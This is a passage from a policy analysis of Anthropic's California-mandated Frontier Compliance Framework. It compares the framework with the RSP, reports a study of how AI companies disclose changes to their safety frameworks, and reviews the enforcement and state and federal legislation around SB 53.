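The delay probably broke no rule, because the 30-day period applies to changes to the FCF, not to the RSP. During the delay, the FCF's older threshold remained the legally relevant one. If it matched the RSP's April wording, the threshold in the legally required FCF was stricter than the one in the voluntary RSP for 16 days.

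### The security-audit commitment

Anthropic removed a commitment to audit its security from the RSP in the February rewrite, but the FCF contains a counterpart. Zhu compares the clause in RSP version 2.2 with section 3 of FCF version 2.

| Subject | RSP v2.2, May 2025 | FCF v2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main commitment | "Develop plans" to audit the design and implementation of the security program | Controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" |
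| Threat models and risk assessments | Independent validation of the results | "Third party risk assessments", with no mention of validating Anthropic's own |
| Checks on controls | An audit of a sample, to see whether the controls work in practice | No method given |
| Simulated attacks | Periodic, broad, independent tests by renowned experts who have done well in competitions | Penetration testing |
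| Use of the findings | Reports to management "on an appropriate cadence" | Used to strengthen security over time |
| Other measures | None in this clause | Programs for reporting vulnerabilities; incident rehearsals |

The RSP clause is more detailed than the FCF's but more weakly worded. In the RSP, Anthropic promised to develop plans for audits and said what it *expected* them to include. In the FCF, it describes testing and independent review as things it already does, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't do them. But the FCF gives an enforcer less to check. A single modest review by an outside firm might satisfy "independently reviewed", though it would clearly fall short of what Anthropic had expected under the old RSP.

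Zhu classifies the commitment as relocated and notes that Anthropic's account of the rewrite never connects it to the FCF. But the FCF wording Zhu used dates from July 2026, because the three earlier versions were no longer available when Zhu collected the documents. We therefore cannot compare the two policies as they stood on the day the RSP clause disappeared.

The changelog lists no change to section 3. If it is complete, the FCF passage has been there since December 2025, and Anthropic had security-review commitments in both documents for about two months. In that case, Anthropic deleted the more detailed version from the RSP in February rather than moving it to the FCF, leaving the shorter version, which California can enforce.

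## How was it received, and can outsiders check or enforce it?

The FCF attracted very little direct comment. Bloomberg Law covered its release in short news items, including Wu's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). At least one early reader complained online that the document was hard to download or copy, and was surprised that Anthropic had written a separate framework. Most of the debate since then has been about SB 53 or the RSP. Zhu's study of the whole industry contains the most detailed outside work on the FCF's revisions, but the FCF is a small part of it.

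### What companies tell readers about their revisions

Zhu asked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. The study covers the safety frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, counting any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly.

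A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. The company gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

| How the company's account treats the change | Example | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
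| Announced, with its direction | Meta stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced: the subject, but not the direction or substance | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting" its review schedule, which had gone from every six months to every twelve | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | OpenAI's changelog left out that it had weakened a commitment to give outside researchers and governments access | 118 | 30% |

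Companies failed to identify 64% of material changes on the strict measure, which counts a partial announcement as no announcement, and 30% on the lenient one. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned these changes about as often as the strengthening ones, but more vaguely.

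The main weakness of the study is that no second person coded the data. Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the later independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Agreement among these models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but not that other people would read the documents the same way. The models agreed least on the distinction between announced and partially announced changes, where two of them fell below the usual minimum level of agreement for even tentative conclusions.

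When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counted by section rather than by commitment, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate is 20%. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether these rates are high for a regulated industry.

### Can anyone check the FCF's changelog?

Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for the FCF because Anthropic had withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 from its hosting portal. Readers can see Anthropic's description of its changes but can't compare the full texts. Some wording from version 1.1 survives in quotations by the Future of Life Institute.

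This makes the legally required document harder to check than the voluntary RSP. Earlier versions of the RSP are still available, and Anthropic has published redlines (marked-up copies showing every change) for five of its eight revisions. It has not published one for the biggest revision, the February 2026 rewrite. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that rewrite. Anthropic's account of it did not identify 58 of them on the strict measure, or 27 on the lenient one.

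The redline for the next RSP revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, marks all five material changes. Someone with only the changelog and version history would have fully identified three of them. Readers of the FCF have only a changelog and no redline.

That changelog is more than SB 53 requires, but its entries are brief. In the entry for version 1.1, Anthropic reports that it revised the tiers in all four risk categories, but not whether they became stricter or looser. Under Zhu's definitions, such changes would count as partially announced, and so would Anthropic's threshold revisions in June and July, although readers can trace the July change through the RSP. The only substantive change with an obvious direction is the addition of tiers for harmful manipulation.

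Anthropic's claim that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under SB 53 is therefore true only in a limited sense. Anthropic has to publish its current framework, and the changelog gives the date and general subject of each revision. If Anthropic dropped an entire risk category, anyone who remembered the old text would notice. But if it made a tier much easier to satisfy and described the tier as "revised", the public couldn't tell. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in March 2026, but outsiders can't rule it out.

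There is also little sign so far that the law has made companies' accounts more informative. Among the revisions Zhu examined, the strict rate was 60% for the three from before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five from after. This is weak evidence, though. One of the later five is the RSP rewrite, which the framework duty probably doesn't cover, and two others are by Microsoft and Naver, which weren't among the five companies San Francisco Public Press listed as covered.

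Governments may be better able than the public to get old versions of the FCF. California's Attorney General could presumably demand them in an investigation. If Anthropic also uses the FCF to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, the EU's AI Office should have received every version and could compare them.

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction, and notes that a redline would satisfy this automatically. A redline doesn't show which changes matter, so a company could hide an important one among dozens of small edits. But a redline would still solve most of the problem with the FCF, and Anthropic already produces them for the RSP. Keeping old versions online would be even easier.

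### Is a disclosure law enough?

The broader dispute is about whether a law like SB 53, which lets companies write their own frameworks, can do much about catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* is among the harsher assessments. It rates the act against ten principles on a four-level scale:

| Rating | Principles |
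|---|---|
| Partial | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| Vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design, reliability |
| Absent | Data stewardship, explainability |

The analysis concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions" and that demonstrated capability and verified compliance are needed instead. This overstates the act's weakness, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments, and the state can fine it for failing to do either. Some of the low ratings also have little to do with catastrophic risk. The data stewardship rating, for example, partly concerns intellectual property in training data.

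Stanford Law School marks SB 53 down on accountability because the act has no independent audits. This criticism is harder to dismiss because it bears on the FCF. Anthropic says in version 2 that outsiders review its security controls, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to show anyone the results.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues for flexibility in regulating AI, which changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective policies. It warns that waiting for better evidence also leaves society exposed, and presents SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Because companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law lets them design their own safety practices, but they must disclose the supporting evidence, and government bodies verify their claims.

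They don't consider the act sufficient. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI systems, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also see how detailed a company's framework should be as an open question that California will have to settle as it implements the law. If the state asked for more detail, Anthropic might have to define its tiers more precisely or explain how it reviews models before using them internally.

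Several of the report's contributors aren't detached judges of the approach, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 California report that first proposed "trust but verify", and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project now works at OpenAI, and another contributor is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

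Both sides want someone other than the company to check its claims, but they disagree on whether a law without mandatory audits is a useful first step. The FCF supports a mixed answer. Because of SB 53, the public has a dated document with commitments that California can enforce, but the public can verify very few of those commitments. Neither the Stanford analysis nor the Carnegie report's summary discusses the FCF.

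Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also defended SB 53 as a first step. In a December 2026 post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in translation as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he rejected the charge that Anthropic had backed a watered-down law. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier prepared a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, and that the bill's authors then had to compromise to keep at least one other large AI company neutral. This is one participant's account, but it fits the amendments, nearly all of which weakened the bill.

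### Who can bring a case?

Only the Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53. An outsider who thinks Anthropic has broken the FCF can publish the allegation and send it to the state, but can't force the state to act.

The complaints against OpenAI show how this works. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, made complaints in February and September 2026. In February, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

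The alleged violation of SB 53 quickly became an argument about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule. The company had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result. The more precise a framework is, the harder it is for a company to defend itself this way, and the easier it is for critics to argue that the company broke its rules. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both a fairly specific rule and its assessment of the model.

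There appears to be no public complaint or enforcement action against Anthropic over the FCF. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic has complied with it, because outsiders would have trouble spotting most violations:

| Commitment in the FCF | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update (v2) | Whether a changelog exists, but not whether Anthropic left something out |
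| Regularly test security controls and have them independently reviewed (v2) | Nothing, unless Anthropic or a reviewer publishes the results |
| Judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable before release (v1.1) | What Anthropic reports about the model, but not all the evidence behind the decision |
| Apply the same process to some internal uses (v1.1) | Very little, because the summaries sent to the state are confidential |

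Employees can see much more than outsiders, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, so the first strong case against any company may well start with an employee.

### Other states and Congress

The FCF's legal position will probably change on 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Anthropic didn't write the FCF for California alone, so it will presumably use it in New York too. If so, breaking one commitment could lead to penalties in both states.

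An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and could matter more. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. Depending on the scope of the audits, an auditor could find out whether the security reviews in the FCF take place and what they cover. Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in getting the Illinois law passed, and he calls it the strongest in the country.

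AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, found that governments still disagree on key terms and on whom the rules should cover. Anthropic already combines Californian and European terms in the FCF, and each new law will make it harder for one document to satisfy them all.

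Congress could also override, or preempt, the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic published its own federal proposal that month. In October, the press obtained a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes the bill, which differs from the June proposal in an important way.

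| | June 2026 proposal | Leaked draft, last edited 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When federal law may override state law | Only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in the proposal | If Congress passes the draft |
| State rules it would override | Specific functions that Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting | Rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation |
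| Outside evaluation | Regular, starting within six months of the law's enactment | Every 180 days |
| Power to stop a model | Several options, including fines, bans on release and court orders | One federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days |

The word "disclosure" in the second row is the important one for the FCF. The examples in Anthropic's June proposal don't include the duty to publish a safety framework, and the proposal asks courts to resolve ambiguities in favor of the states. The leaked draft would have stopped states from imposing their own disclosure rules. California probably could no longer have enforced the FCF, but the federal law would still have required Anthropic to have a safety plan, and the Department of Commerce would have been the regulator.

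It is hard to say whether the draft would have been better or worse overall than SB 53. It included outside evaluation and a way to stop a dangerous model, which SB 53 lacks, and its computing-power threshold for covering a model was a tenth of SB 53's. But it would have prevented states from adding stricter rules on the same subjects, and several of its penalties and deadlines were still blank.

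Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text put the June proposal into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted that reply and was unpersuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for. By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

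In his December post, Amodei conceded that the draft's preemption language was too broad and that he hadn't read the text himself. He wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, which would leave states free to go further. If Congress took that approach, California could keep enforcing the FCF. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass AI legislation, though they may meet resistance from the White House.
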